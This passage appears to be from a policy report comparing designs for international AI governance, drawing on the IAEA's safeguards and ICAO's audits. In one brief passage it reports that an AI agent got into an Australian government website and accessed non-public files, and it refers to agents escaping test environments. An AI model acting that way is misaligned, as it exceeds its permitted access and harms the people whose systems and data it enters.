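They clearly want to keep the assessment of evidence separate. The Commission needs a buffer between its experts and governments, which might otherwise push the findings towards their own interests. The UN's scientific panel on AI already resembles this Commission. A separate scientific body would take on some of a combined regulator's risk assessment, but the regulator would still need enough expertise of its own to apply the findings to a case such as Halden's.

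Ho and colleagues also assign the job of spreading AI's benefits to a different institution from the job of regulating AI, whereas Belfield gives both to his agency. The separation would be incomplete, because they suggest that access to the Collaborative's technology could reward countries for accepting regulation, and the Collaborative would then have to know which countries had complied. They leave open whether other groupings would work better, so their scheme is more useful as a list of jobs than as evidence for dividing them this way.

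### Several specialised bodies

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the search for one institution had faded by early 2024, less than a year after OpenAI's founders called for an IAEA for superintelligence, and that the world would probably get a "regime complex" instead. In political science, this means a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. The regime complex for climate policy includes treaties, the IPCC as scientific assessor, funds for poorer countries, UN agencies, development banks and a coalition of cities. The Call of September 2026 shows that the search for a central institution had not ended, but the argument for a regime complex does not depend on the paper's forecast.

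One argument against a single new body is speed. A treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify, and the Carnegie Endowment considers this impossible for many AI questions in the short and medium term. Existing organisations can start with non-binding agreements and make them stricter as they learn. Dividing the functions among several organisations also lets them work at the same time on understanding the technology, widening access to it and limiting its military use, so a dispute about weapons need not delay a standard for reporting accidents.

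Membership can also vary by task. Some tasks call for every UN member, while others are possible only among a few countries that trust each other or have the relevant technology. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes three parallel efforts in its account of the September 2026 General Assembly: groups of like-minded states, a US-China agreement limited to AI incidents, and UN processes open to every member. The United States was willing to talk to China about incidents the same week it rejected global governance. A single institution would have had to wait until both powers accepted all of its functions.

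Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of other international regimes to compare centralised and fragmented governance. They argue that a central institution would have greater efficiency and political power, but that it risks being slow and brittle and would find it difficult to get many states to join while keeping the rules strict. They conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but warn that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

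Computing thresholds show how such a lock-in could happen. Suppose the founders of a central AI body write a threshold of 10^24 FLOP into its treaty and require every member to approve any change. As training methods improved, the threshold would soon be far too high, and a single government protecting its industry could block the correction. Scher and colleagues avoid this mistake by letting their technical body adjust the numbers. But a mistake in the voting rules would be harder to correct, because the states that benefit from it could usually veto the reform. With several bodies, a group of dissatisfied states could set a better threshold in another one.

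Dividing the functions could also make them more resilient. A quarrel between the United States and China could paralyse Scher and colleagues' central body. Separate bodies might also lose their inspectors in such a quarrel, but they could keep publishing standards for national regulators to use. This is an advantage only if the surviving work is useful without the part that failed. Standards would still be useful, but a licensing body without evidence from inspections would soon be making decisions by guesswork.

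The most familiar objection to having several bodies is forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever organisation suits it best. If Halden's government disliked a strict test for biological weapons, it could support a softer one in another organisation and then claim to follow international standards. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges this risk, especially between the United States and China, and adds that rival bodies can undermine the original ones. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think a well-designed central institution might deter forum shopping, but also that the practice can do good. A country that cannot get a real danger onto one organisation's agenda can take it to another.

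The Carnegie Endowment also concedes that a regime complex, with nobody in overall charge, can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that it makes governments harder to hold to account. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how discord among the major powers can fragment governance to an extreme. Politics affects specialised bodies too. Singapore's foreign minister prefers the ITU for AI standards, but elections for its leadership have become increasingly contentious.

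The four functions in the Carnegie Endowment's scheme are scientific understanding, standards, the sharing of benefits and collective security. Licensing is not among them, and inspection would presumably fall under collective security. The scheme therefore supports separating standards from inspection more clearly than assigning licensing to any particular body.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to persist for now and recommended watching whether the scattered institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate. Six years later, several international bodies assess evidence or write standards, but none can inspect a developer. That looks like adequate progress on evidence and standards and none on inspection. The more likely cause is that the leading states do not want inspectors, and a central institution would not have changed their minds. A serious accident would be a better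 test of the divided arrangement. If several bodies had each seen some of the warning signs, but none had a duty to combine them or act, it would be hard to defend the arrangement on grounds of flexibility.

### The American case against a global authority

The US government does not want any international body to perform these functions. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any global scheme to control "superintelligence", the term President Trump now prefers for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue but warned that it should not lead to global governance. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said. He said sovereign nations, responsible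 companies and free people would secure it instead.

The position predates the Call, so it is not an objection to the Call's details. Kratsios also addressed the Council in September 2025, and Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approvingly summarises his message as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quotes him as saying early in 2026 that AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

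American officials most often give innovation as their reason. According to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), Kratsios told the Council that the United States had acted to keep the frontier moving safely, so there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had made the economic version of this argument in June. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him urging governments to approach AI through opportunity rather than restriction. He calls his alternative "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than to build every part of the supply chain itself.

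This argument is strongest against licensing, since a developer that needs permission has to wait for it, and a mistaken refusal by a worldwide authority would apply everywhere. It is weaker against inspection, which need not delay a release, and weakest against common standards. Ho and colleagues point out that inconsistent national rules can also slow the development and spread of AI, and an exporter would usually rather pass one test than a separate test for each country.

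The sovereignty argument would hold even if a global regulator were fast and competent. Kratsios said that elected representatives in the United States would legislate and regulate on behalf of the American people, and that other governments should do the same for theirs. American voters can remove a legislator who regulates AI badly, but not the board of an international agency. Kratsios was encouraging other countries to regulate, so his claim is about who should regulate.

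However, the people harmed by a model may not be voters in the country that regulates its developer. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that, on the day of the Council meeting, Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. Australia can pass its own laws and penalise the company afterwards, but it has no vote on how carefully American regulators check the test environments that such agents escape from.

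Kratsios also questioned the competence of international bodies. The Indian Express quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and reports that he recommended the UN focus on sharing best practices so that countries can build their own capacity. This is probably his best argument. Most people who have tested a frontier model work for a developer or a handful of national institutes, and a new agency would have to recruit from the same small group. That is a good reason not to give a new agency the power to license next year, but a poor reason to refuse it access to frontier models, since outsiders can hardly learn to judge them without examining them.

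US officials say they already have the tools they need. Kratsios listed government work with developers on testing new models, clearinghouses that coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and existing law enforcement powers. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reports that Trump told the General Assembly the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely.

Few others at the UN made this case. At the Security Council, Amodei asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's, and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN. The American argument could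 still be right, but a country that rejects an international check has to show that its national one works.

### The White House Accord

The most detailed national check so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios spoke. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

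Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control the companies accepted. They will monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of each company's board will receive both reports and make sure someone deals with their findings.

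The outside auditor comes closest to inspection as the Call's signatories imagine it. Halden's auditor might do much of what the imaginary inspectors did, such as repeating tests and comparing logs with declarations. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no common auditor and there is no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Each company also hires its own auditor and decides whether to release its model. The companies therefore control all three functions that the United States refuses to combine in an international body.

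Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a large loophole here and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from a rule that required them, but the question is fair. Other industries have added a layer of oversight above the auditors. Trager and colleagues describe how more than forty organisations certify wood under the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, while a separate body accredits the certifiers. No comparable body oversees the auditors under the Accord.

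The Accord has no formal means of enforcement either. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump called it "morally binding" and that federal agencies have become more active at the same time. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several AI companies under existing law. As a reason for avoiding new rules, he warns that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that works as a "moat" against smaller competitors. An international licensing regime would be open to the same abuse, particularly if the largest developers supplied most of its experts.

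Voluntary national arrangements can also disadvantage small companies. In August 2026 the White House met leading developers to end confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the terms private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. The secrecy also makes Kratsios's advice to the Security Council hard to follow, since other countries can't adopt a best practice they aren't allowed to read.

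Speed is the best argument for the Accord. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026, about three months after signing. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No treaty could put outside auditors into six of the most important AI companies that quickly. But it will be much harder to believe that responsible companies and national law make an international authority unnecessary if the companies miss these dates without consequence, or if one of them releases a model despite an auditor reporting a serious fault.

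## The IAEA: compulsory inspection beside advisory safety standards

Belfield would give an AI agency the IAEA's mix of tasks, while Singapore's foreign minister wants to copy only its verification. The IAEA, founded in 1957, both inspects nuclear material and writes nuclear safety standards. Governments have made the inspections compulsory for most countries but, after almost seventy years, still keep the standards largely advisory. This suggests that strength in one function does not carry over to others in the same agency.

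### What the Statute allows

The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, requires the agency to try to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The agency must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. It therefore promotes nuclear technology by helping members with research, training and equipment, applies safeguards, and writes safety standards to protect health and property.

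National regulators, not the agency, license reactors. The agency's closest equivalent to licensing is in Article XII, which covers projects it assists. For these, it may examine and approve a reactor's design, but only to ensure that the reactor will serve no military purpose, meets health and safety standards and permits effective safeguards. It may then require the operator to follow its safety measures, send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data", and withdraw its materials if the country breaks the conditions and does not correct the breach. For such a project, one organisation would write the rules, approve the design, check compliance and impose the penalty.

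The agency has rarely used all these powers together. The drafters expected members to hand over nuclear material for the agency to store and distribute, and they wrote a long article on how to do it. But most countries bought reactors and fuel directly from suppliers such as the United States, so the agency had few projects that called for the
 combined powers.

The Statute lets the agency apply safeguards or safety standards outside its own projects only when the states concerned ask it to, so the two functions started with the same legal force. Safeguards became compulsory through another treaty, the NPT, which entered into force in 1970 and obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have opened only some civilian sites, and did so voluntarily. Governments have never accepted a comparable general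 duty to follow the agency's safety standards.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards begin with a declaration in which the government tells the agency what nuclear material the country has, where it is and how each facility works. The government then reports every later change. Facility operators do most of the measuring, so inspectors start from the inspected party's own figures and check whether they are true.

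The next step is material accounting, which works like a shop's stocktaking. For each part of a facility and each period, the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and measures 519 kg at the end, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The difference is rarely zero even when nobody has taken any material, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether these causes can explain the gap. This is hard in a large plant. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, measurement errors alone could hide the loss of 80 kg.

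Inspectors are not always on site, so they close containers with seals that show tampering and install cameras to record movements between visits. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is unbroken, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement. If they lose track of the material for long enough, they have to measure all of it again, and they may not be able to find it.

During a visit, inspectors count items, compare them with the books and measure a random sample. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2.5 kg of uranium-235 each, and the operator has secretly emptied ten of them. Inspectors who measure 20 cans have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one empty can, and measuring 40 raises the chance to about 90 percent. The operator could instead remove the same 25 kg by taking 5 percent from every can. A rough instrument might not detect this, so inspectors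 make quick measurements of many items and send a few samples to a laboratory for precise analysis.

Those 25 kg are one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* notes that the agency treats almost all plutonium as usable in weapons, although experts dispute this for plutonium from power reactors. The agency also sets itself a time limit for detecting a diversion, which is shorter for material that needs less work to become a weapon.

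| Material | One significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

AI standard-setters have no equivalent of this table. Some critics think its quantities are too high, but inspectors use them to decide how many cans to open and how often to return.

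Once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each country. If inspectors find a violation, the Statute requires them to report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the country has failed to comply. If it has, the Board calls on it to remedy the failure and reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can suspend its own assistance, and the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

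### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The weakness of the can-counting exercise is that inspectors can sample only the cans they know about. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and the agency regularly inspected the nuclear material it had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights to search the country. They discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never had reason to enter.

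The Iraqis had tried to enrich uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States used in the Second World War and then largely abandoned. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had worried about factories that ran on an unknown principle, but the one that inspectors and foreign intelligence services missed in Iraq used a known method that few people expected anyone to use again. Inspectors who were better scientists might have thought of calutrons, but they would still have had no right to enter the next building.

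The agency's routine methods soon had a clear success. In 1992 its analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the Board reported the case to the Security Council in 1993. Although the inspectors had done their part, governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

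In response to these cases, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit undeclared parts of a nuclear site, normally with a day's notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. They may also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that finished years ago. This access helps the agency assess whether a country has undeclared material, as well as whether the declared material is still there.

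More than 140 countries now have an Additional Protocol in force. Each had to agree to it separately, because the NPT makes only the older, narrower inspections compulsory. Iran signed one in 2003 and applied it for two periods but never ratified it. So countries can choose whether to accept the agency's strongest inspection powers, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

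### Safety by invitation

The agency's safety standards run from general principles to detailed guides on matters such as earthquakes and emergency power. Many national regulators copy them into their own rules. The standards bind the agency in its own operations and bind countries in projects it assists, but a country that builds a reactor without the agency's help can ignore them. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety creates some legal duties, for example to have a regulator. However, its members check one another by discussing national reports at periodic meetings, and there is no penalty for a bad report.

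The agency also sends teams of experts to examine how a plant operates or how a regulator works. They come only when a government invites them, and the government may reject the recommendations in their report. In the terms used for AI, a visit to a regulator resembles a voluntary audit of a state, and a visit to a plant resembles a voluntary inspection of a company.

Safeguards inspectors, meanwhile, have a legal right to enter many of the same plants. Under an NPT safeguards agreement, they are there exclusively to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. They can insist on counting the fuel in a reactor's cooling pond but have no mandate to examine the pumps that cool it. The agency already had the experts, the standards and the access, and governments still chose not to combine them. An AI inspectorate could be limited in the same way. Its officials might be entitled to compare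 Halden's electricity logs with its declared training run but have no right to ask whether the test environment was sealed.

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was the best opportunity in decades to change this. That June, Yukiya Amano, the agency's Director General, proposed to a ministerial conference in Vienna that every country with nuclear power promptly assess its plants against extreme natural hazards. International experts would then review plants the agency chose at random. The world's roughly 440 reactors were too many to review quickly, but Amano argued that operators would take more care if any plant could be chosen. He also wanted stronger safety standards, independent national regulators and a larger role for the agency in emergencies. Governments would still have had to agree to the random reviews, but they would not have chosen which plants the experts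 saw.

In September, member states adopted an Action Plan that left out the random selection but kept the national assessments, the work on standards and regulators, and the improvements in emergency planning. They also said each country with nuclear power plants should "voluntarily host" at least one review of a plant's operation within three years, starting with older plants. The agency would publish the results only with the country's consent. Germany and other countries had wanted a stronger text. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to add a binding rule on reactor design, but in 2015 the convention's members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

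Governments probably resisted compulsory safety reviews because of which countries they would have burdened, not because they saw nuclear accidents as a purely domestic matter. The fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe in 1986. Compulsory safeguards mainly restrict countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers had strong reasons to promote them. Compulsory safety reviews would have fallen on the countries with the most reactors, including the United States, France, Russia and China, and might have forced them to rebuild or close old plants. If so, a state's willingness to accept inspection depends much more on whether it expects mostly to impose inspections or to receive them than on which agency employs the inspectors.

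### Whether promotion weakens verification

The IAEA inspects countries' nuclear programmes and also helps countries build them. Its technical cooperation programme pays for equipment, training and expert advice. Much of this help is for medicine, farming and water supply, but some is for nuclear power and the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel). Critics say this undermines verification, either because the help spreads dangerous skills or because the agency becomes reluctant to confront countries it wants to assist.

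Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested the first version of this charge. Earlier research had linked nuclear assistance from other countries to the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but had left out the agency's own programme, the most widely available source of such help. Brown and Kaplow collected data on the programme's projects since the early 1970s and separated help with the fuel cycle from other kinds. In a statistical analysis that allowed for other differences between countries, they found that those receiving fuel-cycle help were significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and that the effect was large enough to matter in practice.

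The finding deserves attention because the programme is part of the bargain meant to prevent proliferation. But few countries have started weapons programmes since the 1970s, so a handful of cases can strongly influence the result. A government already considering a bomb also has an unusually good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this, because nobody can observe a secret intention directly.

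Two other works dispute that civil nuclear help usually leads towards weapons. Hymans (2011) argues that it may often make it harder for a developing country to build them, because foreign contacts and training can help its best scientists leave, as he contends happened in Tito's Yugoslavia. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that nuclear energy programmes carry a risk but finds that other effects offset it, largely because governments worried about the danger and acted on it. It therefore calls the old fear partly a "self-defeating prophecy". This finding is compatible with Brown and Kaplow's result, since one kind of assistance can raise the risk even if nuclear energy programmes as a whole rarely lead to weapons.

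Even if Brown and Kaplow are entirely right, their study is about what recipients do, not how well the agency inspects them. Promotion might give inspectors more to worry about without making them worse at their work. The evidence for the second version of the charge is thinner. Roberts, who examined whether safeguards could cope with growth in nuclear power, writes that conflicting goals within the agency sometimes slow the adoption of new inspection tools, and that it is unclear which of its missions takes priority. Slower adoption is a plausible drawback of combining promotion with inspection. To measure it, someone would have to show that an inspectorate without a promotional department adopted similar tools faster.

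The strongest reply to both versions is that countries consent to inspection in return for assistance. Many developing countries had no plans to build a bomb and little to gain from proving it, but they wanted reactors, radiotherapy machines and trained staff. Wasil and colleagues find the same exchange in the chemical weapons treaty, whose organisation also helps members with peaceful uses of chemistry. Data on who receives the IAEA's help partly support this reply. Countries that do not share American policy preferences are more likely to receive technical cooperation, and receive more of it, after they make significant concessions on non-proliferation. But they also do better while they sit on the Board, so some of the money seems to buy votes or goodwill.

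Some people think the agency does too little to promote nuclear technology. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* argues that governments have stressed safeguards so much that parts of the Global South cannot see what the agency offers them and have distanced themselves from it. This matters most for the Additional Protocol, because a country that has joined the NPT must accept the basic inspections whether or not it gets any help, but help may persuade it to accept the protocol's stronger ones.

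An agency that both provides aid and inspects can also withdraw the aid when a country cheats. The Board did this to Iran in 2007, when it suspended or restricted about twenty technical cooperation projects after the Security Council had limited such help. Iran kept enriching uranium. The penalty was never likely to change its policy, because the projects were worth far less to it than the enrichment programme. Aid probably works better for persuading countries with modest nuclear ambitions to let inspectors in than for punishing countries with larger ones.

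The agency's spending does not suggest that promotion has crowded out inspection. Verification has received a little under two fifths of recent regular budgets, which exceed €400 million a year. Safety, which states have kept mostly voluntary, has received about a tenth, including spending on security. Nuclear power, other peaceful uses and the management of technical cooperation have together received slightly more than a quarter, and most of the rest has gone on administration. Promotion gets more than verification if the count includes the separate fund for technical cooperation projects, which has a target of more than €90 million a year in voluntary contributions. Even so, verification is the largest single programme in the regular budget.

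### Inspection in Iran

According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the agency investigated and found violations. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then gradually reduced its compliance.

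The present crisis grew out of the agency's years-long effort to get Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over this. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the attacks. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has verified how much survived.

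Inspections seemed to be recovering late in 2025, when the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected. Then a new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In June, Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, still expected access to the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*), but inspectors did not get it.

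On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions. The Statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but the Board put this off three times after June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can veto any Security Council sanctions, which is why Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In October Grossi asked the Council for immediate access, which he said Iran was legally obliged to grant, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

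By mid-November, the only Iranian facility that the agency had recently been able to inspect was the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* also reports that Iran has never let inspectors visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in June 2025. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) confirms that Iran had not let the agency into the bombed sites since the attacks of June 2025.

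Iran blames the attackers. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the bombing of facilities under safeguards caused the agency's loss of continuity of knowledge, as Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports. In the latest statement, on 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency cannot demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The bombing explains why inspectors lost track of the uranium, but not the traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had been investigating since long before the war.

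It is hard to blame any of this on the agency's mix of functions. The Board delayed, but its members split mostly along alliance lines, not over nuclear aid. An inspectorate with no promotional work would have been shut out of the same sites and sent its report to the same Security Council. A licensing power would not have opened the sites either. It would have let the agency declare the enrichment unlawful earlier, which helps build a case, but someone would still have had to enforce the decision.

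### How far the record bears on bundling

The IAEA is good evidence against the argument that combining functions in one agency will make the weak ones stronger. Safeguards inspectors gained new powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but safety reviews stayed voluntary after the Fukushima accident, even though the same Board oversaw both. A founding treaty for an AI institution could produce the same imbalance if it made inspection compulsory and merely mentioned standards. The founders would have to negotiate separately how binding each function should be, whether or not they assigned both to one body.

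The record cannot show whether combining inspection with safety standards did harm, because there is no comparable agency that only inspects. A separate agency for safety might have set stricter standards, or it might have attracted less money and fewer experts. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, see the IAEA's combination of political and technical functions as a strength and want the same for AI. They point out that in 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States before the Security Council about Iraq's weapons. That is impressive evidence of independence, but they attribute it to the secretariat having enough autonomy from governments, which a body that only inspected could also have.

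The IAEA provides almost no evidence about licensing. Its power to approve designs covers only projects that it assists, and it has never decided whether a country may start up an ordinary commercial reactor. An "IAEA for AI" that licensed frontier models would therefore have a power that the IAEA does not have over reactors.

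## Whether auditing states can replace international licences

The IAEA leaves reactor licences to national regulators and reviews a regulator only when its government asks. Governments also issue the licences in aviation, shipping and banking, but international bodies regularly audit how well they do it. Trager and colleagues modelled their plan for certifying states on three of these bodies: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and, in banking, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. None of the three can fine a government or withdraw a company's licence. Foreign governments, port inspectors and banks impose most of the penalties for failing, so it is unclear how much the audits themselves achieve.

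| Step | ICAO | IMO | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a standard | Two-thirds vote of a 36-state Council; a majority of members can block it | Two-thirds vote in committee; takes effect unless enough states object | Consensus of about forty members |
| Departing from it | Notify a "difference" | Object, or grant exemptions | No formal opt-out; rules vary with risk |
| Audit | Up to 790 questions and a public score | Seven-year cycle, no score | Evaluation by other countries, with public ratings |
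| Cost of failure | Other states restrict the country's airlines | Ports inspect and detain its ships | Grey list; banks and investors react |

### How ICAO adopts rules and checks them

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets out a few basic duties, such as issuing or validating pilots' licences and investigating accidents. The technical detail is in nineteen annexes. A commission of experts drafts the standards, and ICAO's Council adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A majority of all member states (now 193) can still reject the text. *Regional aviation safety organisations* (Ratajczyk, 2014) found no case of this happening up to the end of 2013.

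A government that doesn't want to follow an ICAO standard can notify the organization of a "difference" between its own rule and the annex, and the standard then does not bind it. Ratajczyk thinks this option helped the treaty win almost universal membership. The 1919 convention that preceded it made the technical annexes fully binding and let members change them with three quarters of the votes, and both the United States and the Soviet Union stayed out.

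A state whose rules fall below an ICAO standard risks having its licences and airworthiness certificates refused abroad, because other states have to recognise them only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. When ICAO's age limit for pilots was sixty, France sometimes refused to let British airlines into its airspace with an older pilot on board. This pressure depends on governments reporting where their rules differ from ICAO's, and Ratajczyk writes that over 70 percent of members had no working procedure for doing so at the end of 2013.

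ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after a rise in accidents. Auditors work through a list of set questions on a country's aviation law, its regulator, pilot licensing, airlines, aircraft, accident investigation, air traffic control and airports. One question is whether the country has guidance to make sure that accident investigators examine human and organisational causes. If the government cannot produce enough evidence, the auditors mark the answer unsatisfactory and issue a finding. The country's "effective implementation" score is a simple percentage:

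*effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100*

If all 790 questions apply, a country that scores 69 percent has about 245 unsatisfactory answers. Each question counts the same, so a missing manual lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that most affect operational safety.

### Scores, audits and accidents

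According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the average score of 159 states rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. In July 2026, ICAO published its latest worldwide average, which is 69 percent for 2025.

Most of the improvement was in the rules and resources that regulators have. Scores for laws, regulations, organisation, trained staff and technical guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points over the ten years, while scores for the work of licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems rose by an average of only 3.7. Resolving problems improved least, by two points to 57 percent. A government can pass a law in a year with a foreign consultant's help, but grounding an airline that employs thousands of people takes money and some courage.

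The results of repeat audits are weak evidence that ICAO's programme works, although ICAO takes them as a sign that it does. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, but fell in 39, more than two fifths of the total, by an average of 15.3. Revised questions or more thorough auditors may explain some of the falls. The sample is also unusual, because ICAO chooses countries partly by risk and considers requests from governments that want a visit.

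Audits are also rare. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and other activities under the programme and postponed seven more, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that rate, even if every activity were a full audit, each country would get one about every ten years. The programme opened 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. Its new head, Serkan Simitcioglu, sees a need to explore time limits on old results. ICAO has also trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether people use a written procedure.

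The public scores are not always reliable either. Kym Bills, a doctoral researcher in Australia, compared printouts of ICAO's database from different dates. *Surfing ICAO's USOAP CMA online database* (Bills, 2025) reports that the Dutch score for accident investigation fell from 72.7 percent in September 2022 to 6.9 percent in April 2023 and had returned to 68.6 percent by December 2024, although the database gave 2008 as the year of the last audit throughout. Dutch investigators told Bills that ICAO had changed how it displayed data for countries with overseas territories, but ICAO had not published the change. He found problems in the figures for eight of the twelve countries in his sample. These problems concern only one of the eight audit areas, but Bills, Costello and Cattani (2025) thought them serious enough for a journal article, *Problematic international aviation safety data?* A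 government that used the April 2023 score to decide whose airlines to admit could have badly misjudged the Netherlands.

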